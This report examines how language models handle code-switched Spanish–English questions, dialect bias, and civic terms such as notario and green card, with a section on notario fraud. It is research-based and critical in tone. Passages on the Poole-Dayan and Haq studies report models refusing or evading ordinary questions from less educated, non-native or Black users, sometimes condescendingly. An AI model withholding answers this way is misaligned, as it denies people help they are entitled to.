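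Models also tended to lose less accuracy when the representation was closer to English. To test whether this correlation was causal, Park and colleagues shifted the numbers for the non-English words partway toward the average for the English words while a model read a mixed question. The mean score across 13 models rose from 8.8 to 9.6, which suggests that the representation has some effect on the answer.

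The intervention barely helped in Spanish, where the result rose from 10.4 to 10.6. In one Spanish–English example, it changed the model's answer about when a fashion designer left art school from 2018, which was correct, to 2017. French and Toba Batak also gained very little. All three languages use the same alphabet as English, which makes it harder for the software to tell which words to shift. The weak result in Spanish may therefore reflect poor labeling of words, or there may be less to fix in Spanish.

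Switching languages can also change how a model reads an ambiguous sentence. In *la hija de mi esposo que tiene green card* ("the daughter of my husband who has a green card"), either the daughter or the husband could have the card. In *Processing Effects of Code-Switching in Humans and LLMs*, Sokolova, Moskvina and Mirio e Silva gave two models sentences with this kind of ambiguity and varied where the language changed.

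When sentences switched from Spanish to English, the position of the switch affected how both GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash interpreted them. In a phrase like "the daughter of my husband who has a green card", a switch just before "who has a green card" should favor the daughter as the card holder, and a switch before "of my husband" should favor the husband. When sentences switched from English to Spanish, GPT-4.1 showed no such effect and DeepSeek showed the reverse. DeepSeek's glitch rate also rose from 1.5% in single-language sentences to 6.0% in mixed ones. This study does include a Spanish-only baseline, but it measured how the models interpreted ambiguous sentences, not how accurately they answered questions. A wrong reading could matter a great deal when a user asks which relative qualifies for something.

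Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Winata and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested wrote it in English even when most of the question was in another language. When they had GPT-OSS 120B check Qwen3 30B's reasoning, it found more flaws with mixed-language questions than with English ones. The most common flaws were unsupported claims, unjustified conclusions and ambiguous facts.

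The study doesn't establish that moving into English caused the flaws. Reasoning in English could help when the relevant rules are in English. It would do harm if the model first mistranslated a word, for example by taking *aplicación* to mean a phone app, and then reasoned correctly from that mistake.

### Search and the reply

Web search can correct a chatbot's errors or add new ones. Zeng and colleagues tested the search step by using a language model to rewrite queries as mixed-language text, while leaving the English document collections unchanged. The scores below are averages over five datasets, and they are higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

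| Search model | English queries | Spanish–English queries |
|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 (built for English) | 51.8 | 41.5 |
| Arctic-Embed-m-v2.0 (multilingual) | 64.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (multilingual) | 73.7 | 69.8 |

The multilingual models lost three or four points, much less than the one built for English. Zeng and colleagues report far larger losses on the task of reordering a list of candidate documents, where Qwen's score fell from 63.1 to 36.2. That fall is nearly the same size in Chinese, Japanese, German and Spanish, and much larger than the search results would suggest. Part of it may come from how they ran the task, so the search scores are the safer guide.

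This comparison also uses English as the baseline. Zeng and colleagues also compared mixed queries with queries entirely in Chinese, using Chinese documents. Three multilingual models scored 4.6 to 7.9 points lower on the mixed queries. Mixing can therefore hurt performance relative to a language other than English, at least when the documents are in that language.

A Spanish speaker looking for a US agency's rules is in a different position, because many of the pages are in English. A query such as *renovar driver's license con green card vencida* shares its key terms with those pages, while a query in standard Spanish may share almost none. The mixed query might therefore retrieve the English page more easily than a standard Spanish one would, and the agency's Spanish page less easily. This is a guess, because the study has no Spanish-only queries for comparison.

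It is also uncertain how often a mixed query reaches the search engine. A chatbot can write its own search query, and it may translate the question first. The search models' difficulty with mixed text would then hardly matter, but a translation error would make the chatbot search for the wrong thing. To measure this, researchers would have to record the queries that chatbots send.

*Beyond Bilingual* described models' choice of reply language as unreliable for mixed input. Park and colleagues asked for replies in English, so their accuracy scores don't measure whether a user would have received an answer she could read. Someone who writes "driver's license" and "green card" in an otherwise Spanish question may know little other English. If the chatbot replies in English because of those words, even a correct answer may be of little use to her.

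### Does machine-written mixing resemble real writing?

Language models wrote all the mixed Spanish–English test questions in CodeMixQA and in the search study. If models mix languages differently from people, the scores may not reflect how well models answer real users.

Winata and colleagues asked native speakers to rate a sample of 100 questions in each version. On a five-point scale, the Spanish–English versions got these average ratings for naturalness:

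- Spanish grammar: 4.71
- Selective mixing: 4.52
- Random mixing: 4.41
- English grammar: 4.02

These are good ratings, and the raters gave all four versions more than 4.9 for preserving the meaning. Random mixing did surprisingly well, either because GPT-5.2 avoided switches that would sound odd or because the Spanish raters were generous. The French raters gave the version with English grammar only 1.09, which suggests that standards differed a good deal between groups.

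Models scored slightly lower on the mixed questions that sound most natural, which use the other language's grammar, than on those that use English grammar. The averages over all languages and models were 14.4 and 14.9. The gap was wider for some models, including GPT-OSS 120B (21.1 and 24.1). A benchmark built on English sentences with Spanish words inserted would therefore slightly overestimate how well a model handles the kind of mixing that people find natural.

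The raters had no human-written questions to compare the text with, so their high ratings don't show that it resembles what people write. Heredia, Labaka and colleagues (2025), in *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text*, made that comparison for English and Spanish. They translated real mixed sentences, most of them from social media, into English, then had five models turn the English back into mixed text. Fourteen people compared the models' versions and the originals in pairs, without knowing who or what had written each one.

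| Version | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Original human sentence | 77% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on mixed text | 55% |
| NLLB (a translation model), trained on mixed text | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained on mixed text | 46% |
| GPT-4o, given five examples | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, given five examples | 35% |

The shares count a tie as half a win. The human originals did even better on sentences from literary nonfiction, winning 87% of their comparisons. In one social media post, the writer switched to English for "and we still single". GPT-4o wrote that part in Spanish as *y nosotros seguimos solteros*, which is correct but loses the switch and the informal grammar.

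GPT-4o is older than GPT-5.2, which generated CodeMixQA, so the gap has probably narrowed. The two findings are also compatible, because a bilingual reader can find a sentence acceptable even if it is tidier than what she would type herself.

This is hard to check automatically. Heredia and colleagues found that standard automatic measures didn't match people's preferences, and that language models used as judges agreed with people only to a limited extent. This weakens one step in the work of Mohamed and colleagues, who chose their method of writing mixed text because GPT-4o judged the results better.

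Even the real sentences in Heredia's data don't fully represent the questions immigrants ask. To exclude borrowings, the team kept only sentences with at least two words in each language. This also removed Spanish sentences with a single English noun, such as *Ya mandé el form*, which people with little English are probably the most likely to write.

However, artificial wording probably doesn't explain the whole loss. Zeng and colleagues wrote some of their Chinese–English and Japanese–English queries by hand, with a second person checking each one, and the search models did worse on those too. Their Spanish–English queries were all machine-written.

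### Prompting, training and translation

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that the text mixes English with another language. Mohamed and colleagues tested this instruction, and the results were very uneven. With French nouns, Qwen 2.5 72B improved from 65% to 71%, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 67% to 64% and Llama 3.2 3B from 47% to 32%. With Chinese nouns, Llama 3.1 70B fell by 17 points.

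Qwen scored 71% on mixed text with the added instruction and 69% on the original English tests, which had no added instruction. An instruction might have raised the English scores too, so these results don't show that Qwen handles mixed text better than English. A developer who wants to use such a prompt would have to test it on the model they use, and again after each update.

Further training on mixed text helped more consistently, but only partly made up for the drop in scores. Mohamed and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to produce mixed sentences from English and another language, using about 14,600 examples made from TED talk transcripts. Its score on English text with French nouns rose about three points from 52%, still below the 59% it had reached in plain English. Its score with Arabic nouns rose about four points.

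All of that training used English sentences with foreign nouns. A Spanish-speaking immigrant is more likely to put English nouns in Spanish sentences, and the French results suggest that this kind of mixing causes models fewer problems even without extra training. Training on such sentences might therefore bring smaller gains, unless it also taught the model the vocabulary of US Spanish. Real examples of code-switching would be the best training data, but they are scarce.

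A system could also translate the question into one language before answering it. Heredia and colleagues found that models translated mixed text into English more reliably than they produced mixed text. Two annotators rated a sample of 100 English translations by the model Command R at 4.5 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. People correcting the translations for the test set left about three-quarters of a checked sample unchanged.

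These were mostly short social media posts, and the researchers didn't test whether translation leads to better answers. But the ratings suggest that even a 2024 model could understand most mixed Spanish and English. A chatbot could search with both an English and a Spanish version of the question, keep the user's original wording for reference, and reply in the language of her sentences. The remaining quarter of the translations would still be a concern, since a small mistake about a deadline or a document can change the answer.

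## Do models treat people differently because of how they write?

Suppose someone asks for help with an *aplicación* for food assistance, meaning the form. If a chatbot replies with advice about phone apps, it has misinterpreted the word. But a chatbot could also interpret the word correctly and still treat her unequally, giving her a worse answer than it would give someone who wrote *solicitud* because her wording resembles text by or about immigrants. For example, it might skip a step or add a warning about immigration status that she didn't ask for.

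The two problems need different remedies. Training a model on more US Spanish should reduce misunderstandings, but it could also make the model better at guessing who is writing. Something similar has happened in English. In 2024, Fleisig and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on messages from native speakers of ten varieties of English. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) recounts that GPT-4 understood the messages better than GPT-3.5, but its stereotyping was 18 percentage points higher.

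Accuracy scores don't distinguish between a model misunderstanding a question and treating the writer differently. Either could explain the loss of about 11% that Winata and colleagues measured on mixed-language questions, although misunderstanding seems likelier when the question is about a fire in a mosque.

### Spanglish and Hinglish prompts

The most directly relevant study, *Code-switching as a Bias Indicator in LLMs* (Ducel, Névéol and colleagues, 2026), examines whether code-switching signals a user's ethnicity and brings out racist or xenophobic bias. The researchers had three popular language models write texts from prompts in Spanglish and Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English), then compared these with texts from single-language prompts. Of more than 84,000 pairs, about half were not equivalent in meaning, and about a quarter could harm Hispanic or Indian people.

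There were too many pairs to read (84,000), so the team sorted them with a decision tree, a fixed series of automatic checks. The checks used reference data on word meanings, lists of known stereotypes, software that labels each word's part of speech, and classifiers that rate how positive or negative a text is.

Two responses can differ without either being harmful, so difference and harm need separate checks. Suppose an English prompt and a mixed Spanish–English prompt both ask for a story about a man's first day at work. If the English prompt produces a story about an accountant and the mixed prompt produces one about a teacher, the difference is harmless. If the mixed prompt produces a story about a gardener, the story may reflect a stereotype about Hispanic men, but showing this would require a pattern across many stories.

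A difference in meaning is also not necessarily an error, since a story has no correct answer. Models often write different texts from the same prompt, so the 50% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often those texts would differ in meaning. If the question is about public services, a different reply to the mixed version could even be better, if it explains an English term. Two answers could also match in meaning and both be wrong.

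The 25% figure covers possible harms that automatic checks flagged. These checks might mark a sad story about a Hispanic family as negative even if it isn't prejudiced, and a word list could easily miss a condescending tone. The figure also combines Spanish and Hindi. *Le code-switching comme indicateur de biais dans les LLM*, a French summary of the work, concludes that language models spread bias and negatively affect communities that face discrimination. The two percentages support a weaker conclusion, that mixing languages often changes what models write and that some of the changes could be harmful. Some changes may also come from misreading the prompt.

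### Users who say who they are

Researchers can rule out misreading by keeping the question identical and changing only what the model is told about the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B this way. The study put a short biography of an imaginary or anonymized user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 817 on common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

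On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and non-native English speakers than when they were given no biography. The drop was largest for users who were both. On the science questions, the drops were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant. Foreign origin alone mattered much less. Among highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama showed essentially no differences, while Claude did worse for Iranian users.

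Claude also declined to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The other two models showed no such increase. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It answered the same questions correctly for other users, so it withheld answers it could have given. After reading the refusals, Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged about 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users.

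This is strong evidence of unequal treatment in three models from 2024, but much weaker evidence of how models treat a Honduran immigrant who writes in Spanish today. All the questions were in English, and the country comparison included no biographies of Latin Americans. A language model also wrote most of the biographies, and it may have exaggerated the effect by caricaturing people.

People rarely describe themselves when they ask a science question, but those who ask about public services often say where they come from and how long they have been in the country, because the answer depends on it. Some chatbots also remember personal details from earlier conversations, so these details can affect an answer even if the user doesn't repeat them.

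*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effect of writing style alone with that of a stated profile, in English. In some prompts, the user said he was Black, Singaporean or white. In others, he didn't state his identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English. Two fairly small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, then completed sentences taken from Wikipedia.

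Gemma failed to complete the task more often for the stated Black profile than for the stated white one. Most of these failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than explicit refusals. Qwen had no refusals. With African American English and no stated profile, the problem mostly disappeared, but the completions were slightly more negative in tone relative to the Wikipedia originals.

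So we can't assume that the results for stated profiles apply to someone whose background shows only in her vocabulary and spelling. These results also don't show that dialect is safe, because the dialect appeared only in the instruction, in rather exaggerated lines such as "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and the sentence to complete stayed in standard English.

### What models associate with a dialect

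Another method is to ask the model about the writer. In a matched-guise experiment, which psychologists devised in the 1960s, listeners hear the same content in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers. Any difference in the ratings reflects the listeners' attitudes to the language or dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method for language models, using texts in African American English and standard American English. It measured how likely the models were to follow each text with particular adjectives about its writer.

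The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that experiments had recorded in people. When asked to make hypothetical decisions, the models were more likely to give speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, made the models' explicit statements about Black people more positive, which hid the prejudice but didn't remove it.

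The models were GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*. All are now several generations old. The result matters mainly as history and because it prompted later tests.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, the bias was still there but mostly small to moderate. It grew when they rated both versions together, with DeepSeek's average effect, for example, rising by about half. Naming the dialect often made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann's team had found that models were more favorable when race was explicit.

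The largest gaps were in how articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated the tweets seemed. These traits describe the writing as much as the writer, so a model that was simply worse at interpreting the dialect might give similar ratings. Differences in formality may also contribute, because the African American English versions are real tweets and the standard versions are rewrites by paid annotators. The lower ratings for intelligence are harder to explain this way.

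The side-by-side result matters more when an agency uses a model to rank written applications than when a chatbot answers one person's question. Ranking is much closer to the setting in which the bias grew, because the model compares applicants with each other.

Abdullah and Orji found bias in the same direction when they tested ten open models on a housing scenario. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin made negative descriptions of a prospective tenant, neighbor or roommate more likely. Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices, did better than standard American English when the models assessed tenants, but worse as the relationship became more personal. Both Nigerian varieties come from the same country, so the models' associations depend on prestige as well as origin. If this holds in Spanish, models could treat an educated Dominican's formal Spanish differently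 from the everyday Spanish of a Dominican neighborhood, much as teachers in the United States prefer some varieties to others.

These replications reuse tweets from the same collection as the 2024 study, so they are not fully independent. They also measure ratings or probabilities, and a negative association does not necessarily change a model's answer to a question about a driver's license.

The closest parallel to immigrant Spanish is Straattaal, an urban Dutch variety with words from several immigrant languages. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) reports that models associate Straattaal with people who have a migration background. The association was generally stronger in larger commercial models, possibly because they contain more information about the variety. It is partly accurate as a description of who speaks Straattaal,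 so it may do no harm unless it leads models to treat those speakers worse.

### Prejudice in Latin American Spanish

*SESGO* (Robles, Bernal and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 4,156 Spanish prompts about gender, race, class and migration in Latin America. Many of the prompts build on popular sayings. One, based on a saying about laziness, describes a Black player and a white player without revealing which of them the question is about, so the correct answer is "unknown". Other versions add the missing information.

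The study's bias score combines how often a model is wrong with whom its errors disadvantage:

**bias score** = ± √((1 − accuracy)² + (*T* − *O*)²)

Here *T* is the share of all answers that wrongly disadvantage the stigmatized group, and *O* is the share that wrongly disadvantage the other group. The sign shows which group fares worse, and zero is ideal. The team also ran a subset of the prompts in both English and Spanish. These are the results when the information was missing:

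| Model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Spanish | Bias score, English | Bias score, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.5% | 97.6% | 0.049 | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.8% | 97.0% | 0.081 | 0.042 |
| DeepSeek R1 (7B) | 98.0% | 95.8% | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.9% | 83.3% | 0.132 | 0.182 |
| Llama 3.1 Uncensored | 71.1% | 52.3% | 0.313 | 0.509 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 64.8% | 44.9% | 0.369 | 0.573 |

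Llama 3.1 Instruct appears far more prejudiced in Spanish than in English, mostly because it more often answers when it should say "unknown". The share of its errors that disadvantaged the stigmatized group was similar in both languages (66% in English and 64% in Spanish), but it made many more errors in Spanish, so more people would face a stereotyped answer.

Robles and colleagues conclude that bias protections built for English don't transfer well to Spanish. That fits the results for the Llama models, but two of the six models did better in Spanish on these prompts, and all six had scores closer to zero in Spanish when the prompt supplied the missing information.

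The results on migration are more worrying. On prompts with missing information, GPT-4o mini scored 0.514 for xenophobia and no more than 0.07 in any other category. Gemini scored 0.285 for xenophobia and less than 0.04 in every other category. The xenophobia prompts draw on hostile social media posts about migrants within Latin America, particularly Venezuelans, and have no English counterpart. The gap could therefore reflect the kind of stereotype rather than the language.

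SESGO measures bias about people described in a prompt. It does not vary how the user writes, so it can't show whether a Venezuelan who asks for help in Venezuelan Spanish gets a worse answer. For this bias to make her answer worse, the model would have to infer her nationality from her wording, and the bias would then have to carry over into its reply. Both steps are plausible, but the study doesn't test them.

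### When adapting to the user helps

Some differences in treatment help the user. Someone who writes in informal Spanish may prefer short sentences and an explanation of the English terms on a form. A reasonable test is whether the facts stay the same. The deadline, the fee and the list of accepted documents shouldn't depend on whether the user wrote *aplicación* or *solicitud*.

Models may give people different answers because of how they write. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used real conversations from a collection covering 1,396 people to test whether signs of a user's identity change factual answers. One set of questions gave all the details needed to decide whether someone qualified for a US government benefit, but the answers still varied with how the user wrote. So did answers to questions about law, medicine and salaries. The conversations also contained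 opinions and different topics, so wording may not explain all of the variation, but none of these should affect eligibility.

Adapting to users also goes wrong when the model guesses incorrectly about them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that models infer users' gender and race from stereotypical cues, and that for some groups the inference persists even after the user states a different identity. It recommends that models stay neutral about traits the user hasn't mentioned.

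Treating every user the same could also leave out information that immigrants need. A woman who asks in Caribbean Spanish what papers she needs for a Florida driver's license may need to hear about immigration documents if she is from Santo Domingo, but not if she is from San Juan. The chatbot may not be able to tell from her Spanish, so it should ask or cover both cases.

No study described here asked a model the same public-service questions in standard Spanish and in US Spanish and checked whether the facts in the answers changed. Ducel's team came closest by including Spanglish, but they measured differences in meaning and possible harm, not correctness. A direct test would ask each version several times to allow for ordinary variation. It would also have the model restate the US Spanish question in standard Spanish in a separate conversation. If the restatement is accurate but the answers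 to the US Spanish version are still consistently worse, misunderstanding is unlikely to be the cause.

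## Why do civic terms cause errors?

A civic term is a name for a public procedure, benefit, office, document or legal status. If a chatbot misreads an everyday word such as *guagua*, the rest of the sentence will often correct it. Context is less help with civic terms, because a question can make perfect sense under two readings that lead to different laws or offices. The difficulties are of four kinds:

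| Difficulty | Example | Likely error in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Several Spanish names for one thing | A ballot is a *boleta* or a *papeleta*, and food stamps are *estampillas* or *cupones* | It uses a word that isn't on the user's form |
| One word for different institutions | A *notario* is a legal professional in much of Latin America, and a US notary public is not | It describes the wrong institution |
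| A US term with no Spanish counterpart | "At large", for an official who represents a whole city or county | It uses a literal translation that means little |
| An English name kept in Spanish | "Green card" | It translates the name into one that means something else |

Having several Spanish names for one civic term is usually the mildest problem. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Glosario de terminología electoral* translates "ballot" as *papeleta de votación*, while the Oregon Secretary of State's *Glosario de Términos Electorales* (2025) uses *boleta*. iCivics' *Elections Glossary* (2026) uses both words in a single entry. Most voters who know one word could work out the other, although a *boleta* is also a sales receipt in Chile and a *papeleta* is a traffic ticket in Peru. *Estampillas* and *cupones*, both used for food stamps, are more confusing because they can also mean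 postage stamps and discount coupons, and neither resembles the program's official name, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP).

When Spanish has no counterpart for a US term, translators have to invent one, and their choices differ. For "at large", the Election Assistance Commission uses *en general*, which normally means "in general". Yakima County's *Spanish* (2024), a glossary from Washington State, requires either *incluye al distrito entero* ("includes the whole district") or *sin restricciones geográficas* ("without geographic restrictions"). The county's versions are clumsier but more informative for voters.

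English names such as "green card" should be the easiest for a model to handle, unless it translates them. In Spain, *carta verde*, a literal translation, means an insurance certificate for driving abroad. If a reply gives both names, as in *tarjeta de residente permanente (green card)*, the user can recognize the document in Spanish instructions and when a clerk mentions it in English.

### How a question about a *notario* can go wrong

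Notaries in Mexico can give legal advice, but they must first have a law degree, work for another notary and pass a rigorous exam, according to Type Investigations' *Fraudsters Target Immigrants Seeking Legal Help* (2025). US notaries public mostly witness signatures and may not give legal advice.

Suppose a woman from Puebla, Mexico, who now lives in Houston asks a chatbot, *¿Un notario me puede ayudar con mis papeles?* ("Can a notario help me with my papers?"). By *papeles* she means her immigration papers, but the word could also refer to a will or the deed to a house. A harmful answer could come about like this:

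1. The question is in Spanish and doesn't mention a country. Much of the Spanish text about notaries that the model learned from probably describes Spain or Latin America.
2. The model replies that a *notario* is a legal professional who can advise her and prepare her documents, which is roughly true in Mexico.
3. She sees a storefront in Houston with *notario* on the sign and assumes this is the professional the chatbot described.
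4. The person inside promises her a work permit within weeks and files an asylum application that has almost no chance of success.
5. The government rejects the application and starts proceedings to deport her.

The first two steps are hypothetical. None of the studies described here tested a chatbot on this question, and a strong current model may well answer it correctly. The remaining steps happen to people even when no chatbot is involved. In *Combating Notario Fraud in California*, Lough and Rivas (2026) list the fast work permit among the most common lies that clients of their legal aid organization have heard from notarios. They use "notario" for anyone who practices immigration law without authorization, including travel agents and tax preparers.

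A chatbot could also understand the word but give an incomplete answer. It might correctly say that a notary can certify her signature but leave out the warning she needs. The State of Connecticut's *Notario Fraud* explains that only licensed attorneys and certain accredited representatives can give legal advice about immigration. Those representatives need not be lawyers, but the Federal Trade Commission's *A Fotonovela*, a comic-style guide for immigrants, says they must work for an organization that the government recognizes.

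Some terms that fraudsters use sound official but don't name a real law. Lough and Rivas describe notarios who promise a green card under *la Ley de Diez Años* ("the Ten-Year Law") to anyone who has lived in the country for more than ten years. A real provision that resembles it lets an immigration judge cancel the deportation of someone who has been in the country for ten years, but only if, among other conditions, deportation would cause exceptional hardship to a spouse, parent or child who is a citizen or permanent resident. If someone asks how to apply under the Ten-Year Law, a chatbot that only describes the real provision could make the false promise seem true. Its answer should begin with the fact that no law gives people a green card just for the years they have spent in the country.

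*Arreglar sin salir* (roughly, "fix your papers without leaving") is harder to deal with. Some immigrants really can get a green card without leaving the United States, so a chatbot can't treat the phrase as a sure sign of fraud. But *Need and Greed* (Krajelis, 2026) reports that an attorney sold this promise to tens of thousands of Spanish speakers. She gave up her Washington law license in May 2026 and faces two lawsuits from former clients. Advice to "see a lawyer, not a notario" therefore isn't always enough protection.

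### How common is the fraud?

Lough and Rivas say that no accurate current figure exists for how many people notarios defraud each year, largely because victims are afraid to report the crime. They cite a study from nearly thirty years ago in which 71% of undocumented immigrants who received legal advice in Los Angeles County had gone to a notario.

Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission suggest that immigration scams have become more common. ProPublica analyzed more than 6,200 complaints that the agency received over five years. It found about 960 a year from the start of 2021 until the 2024 election, and nearly 2,000 in 2025. People reported losing at least $94.4 million in total. These figures include scams unrelated to the word *notario*, such as those in which callers pose as federal officers and demand gift cards.

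One victim was Jasmir Urbina, an asylum seeker from Nicaragua living in New Orleans. She found someone on Facebook who claimed to have a law degree and to work for Catholic Charities. Urbina and her husband paid nearly $10,000, and she attended a fake five-minute hearing by video. The supposed lawyer then told her she had won residency and could skip her real court date. After she reported the fraud, immigration agents arrested her at a check-in and put her on a plane to Nicaragua.

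The meaning of *notario* doesn't seem to have misled Urbina, though ProPublica calls this notario fraud. She thought she was dealing with an attorney, so a chatbot that explained the difference between a *notario* and a notary public wouldn't have protected her. A license number might not have protected her either, since Krajelis describes a scammer whose business cards carried a real Florida attorney's bar number. Catholic Charities advises people to contact an organization directly, by phone or in person, rather than through social media. A chatbot should include this whenever it advises someone to find a lawyer.

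### How officials choose a term

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that supports election officials, wrote its 1,299-term Spanish glossary to make election terms more uniform. Each entry under A gives one Spanish term, with no information about where people use it or what voters from other countries might say instead. This gives officials a consistent word to print, but it won't help a chatbot recognize the other words voters use.

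The same term can also mean different things in different states. According to the glossary, some places use "absentee ballot" to mean voting by mail, while others use it to mean early voting. The commission recommends checking with state and local officials when a term differs from its definitions. A chatbot might translate *papeleta de voto en ausencia* correctly and still describe the wrong procedure if it doesn't have the user's state.

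Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act requires some places to provide ballots, registration forms, instructions and other election materials in a minority language as well as English. Congress added it in 1975. For Spanish, it generally applies to a county or similar area in which both of these conditions hold:

- More than 10,000 voting-age citizens, or more than 5% of them, belong to the Spanish-speaking minority and don't speak English well enough to take part in elections.
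- The illiteracy rate in that group is above the national rate.

The Census Bureau decides every five years which places qualify. Its December 2021 list had 331 jurisdictions, for all languages together.

The law requires Spanish but does not prescribe a word for "ballot". Under the Justice Department's regulations, translations must be clear, complete and accurate, and the department considers whether officials consulted local speakers. An official in Yakima County can therefore require *boleta* even though the Election Assistance Commission prefers *papeleta*. A chatbot answering a voter there should use the county's word, because she will see it on her ballot.

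Section 203 covers only elections. It doesn't require anyone to provide a food assistance form or a green card application in Spanish.

### Language access since 2025

Outside elections, federal support for Spanish has shrunk since President Trump made English the official language in 2025. These are the main steps:

- **March 2025:** Executive Order 14224 made English the official language. It revoked Executive Order 13166, which since 2000 had required federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. The Migration Policy Institute's *Shifting Priorities* puts their number at nearly 28 million.
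- **April 2025:** The Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance on language access, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025).
- **July 2025:** The Justice Department announced a coordinated effort to "minimize non-essential multilingual services" across federal agencies. It also planned to suspend LEP.gov, a federal website of language-access resources, while it reviewed the content.
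- **July 2026:** The Department of Homeland Security withdrew its 2011 guidance for the organizations it funds, as Quintero Bonilla (2026) reports in *Crece la incertidumbre para millones de inmigrantes*.
- **November 2026:** New Justice Department guidance said that agencies "should strive to operate solely in English", according to a Washington Sun report quoted in Political Wire's *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only* (2026).

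None of this repeals Section 203 or Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by national origin in programs that receive federal money. Courts have held that refusing language help can sometimes count as this kind of discrimination. The National Health Law Program argues in *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* that the 2025 order applies only to federal agencies, so state and local health departments and other recipients of federal money have the same duties as before.

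Those duties may be hard to enforce. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies*, the Supreme Court has ruled that private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. Someone who simply can't get a form in Spanish would usually have to rely on action by the federal government, which is now trying to reduce its own use of languages other than English.

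Official Spanish-language pages connect the names immigrants use for forms and offices with the English names. If agencies remove these pages or stop updating them, a chatbot with web search may rely more on old copies, advertisements or pages from other countries.

The Justice Department also encourages agencies to consider AI and machine translation, according to Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’*. This could produce more Spanish text at low cost, but it could also put the errors described here into official documents. If a program translated "notary public" as *notario público* and nobody corrected it, a government page would add to the confusion that fraudsters exploit.

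### Arizona questions, Mexican answers

Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* describes an October 2024 test that shows how models can answer for the wrong country. The news outlet worked with a research lab at the Institute for Advanced Study and Factchequeado, a fact-checking group for Latino communities. They took 25 questions that an Arizona voter might ask and put them to five models in both English and Spanish. The models were Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x7B.

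Among the 250 answers, 52% of the Spanish ones and 43% of the English ones contained inaccurate information. A summary box on the same page gives "half" for Spanish and 40% for English. The article doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the gap between the languages is nine points with the first figures and about ten with the second.

That gap is uncertain. The main figures correspond to about 65 inaccurate answers out of 125 in Spanish and 54 out of 125 in English. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. They aren't fully independent, since every model answered the same questions. The fact-checkers also counted an answer as inaccurate if it contained a broken link, so the percentages include more than false statements about elections.

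All five models are now far out of date. Even in 2024, the results didn't necessarily apply to the chatbots the public used. The team sent its questions to the models through testing software, while a consumer chatbot may have web search or know roughly where the user is.

The wrong-country answers are more informative than the percentages. One question was "What does it mean if I'm a federal only voter?" In Arizona, this is someone who hasn't provided adequate proof of citizenship and so can vote only in federal elections. These are two of the models' answers:

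| Model and language | Country | Explanation of the term |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, English | United States | Wrong: voters in territories such as Puerto Rico |
| Llama 3, Spanish | Mexico | None: described voting in Mexico |
| Claude 3 Opus, English | United States | Wrong: people who had recently moved to a state |
| Claude 3 Opus, Spanish | None assumed | None reported: suggested contacting election authorities in "your country or region", such as Mexico or Venezuela |

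Proof News reports that the models often gave information about Latin America or Spain when asked in Spanish, but it doesn't say how many answers did so. Mexico is an understandable guess for this question because it has far more Spanish speakers than the United States. It also holds both federal and state elections, so a translation of "federal only voter" could plausibly refer to voters there.

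### Wrong place or unknown word?

On the Spanish version of the Arizona question, Llama failed to infer where the user lived. On the English version, both models identified the right country but got the term's meaning wrong. Even if Llama had correctly placed the Spanish question in Arizona, it might have repeated its mistake about Puerto Rico.

A model may have learned both meanings of *notario* but use the wrong one because the prompt doesn't include the user's location. Adding *Vivo en Texas* ("I live in Texas") could fix that. It would help much less with *estampillas* if the model hasn't learned that the word can mean food stamps.

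Proof News didn't test whether naming the state would help. A researcher could find out by asking the Arizona question in three versions, each in a new conversation and several times over:

1. in Spanish, with no location
2. in Spanish, with *Vivo en Arizona* added
3. in Spanish, with both the state and the English term "federal only voter"

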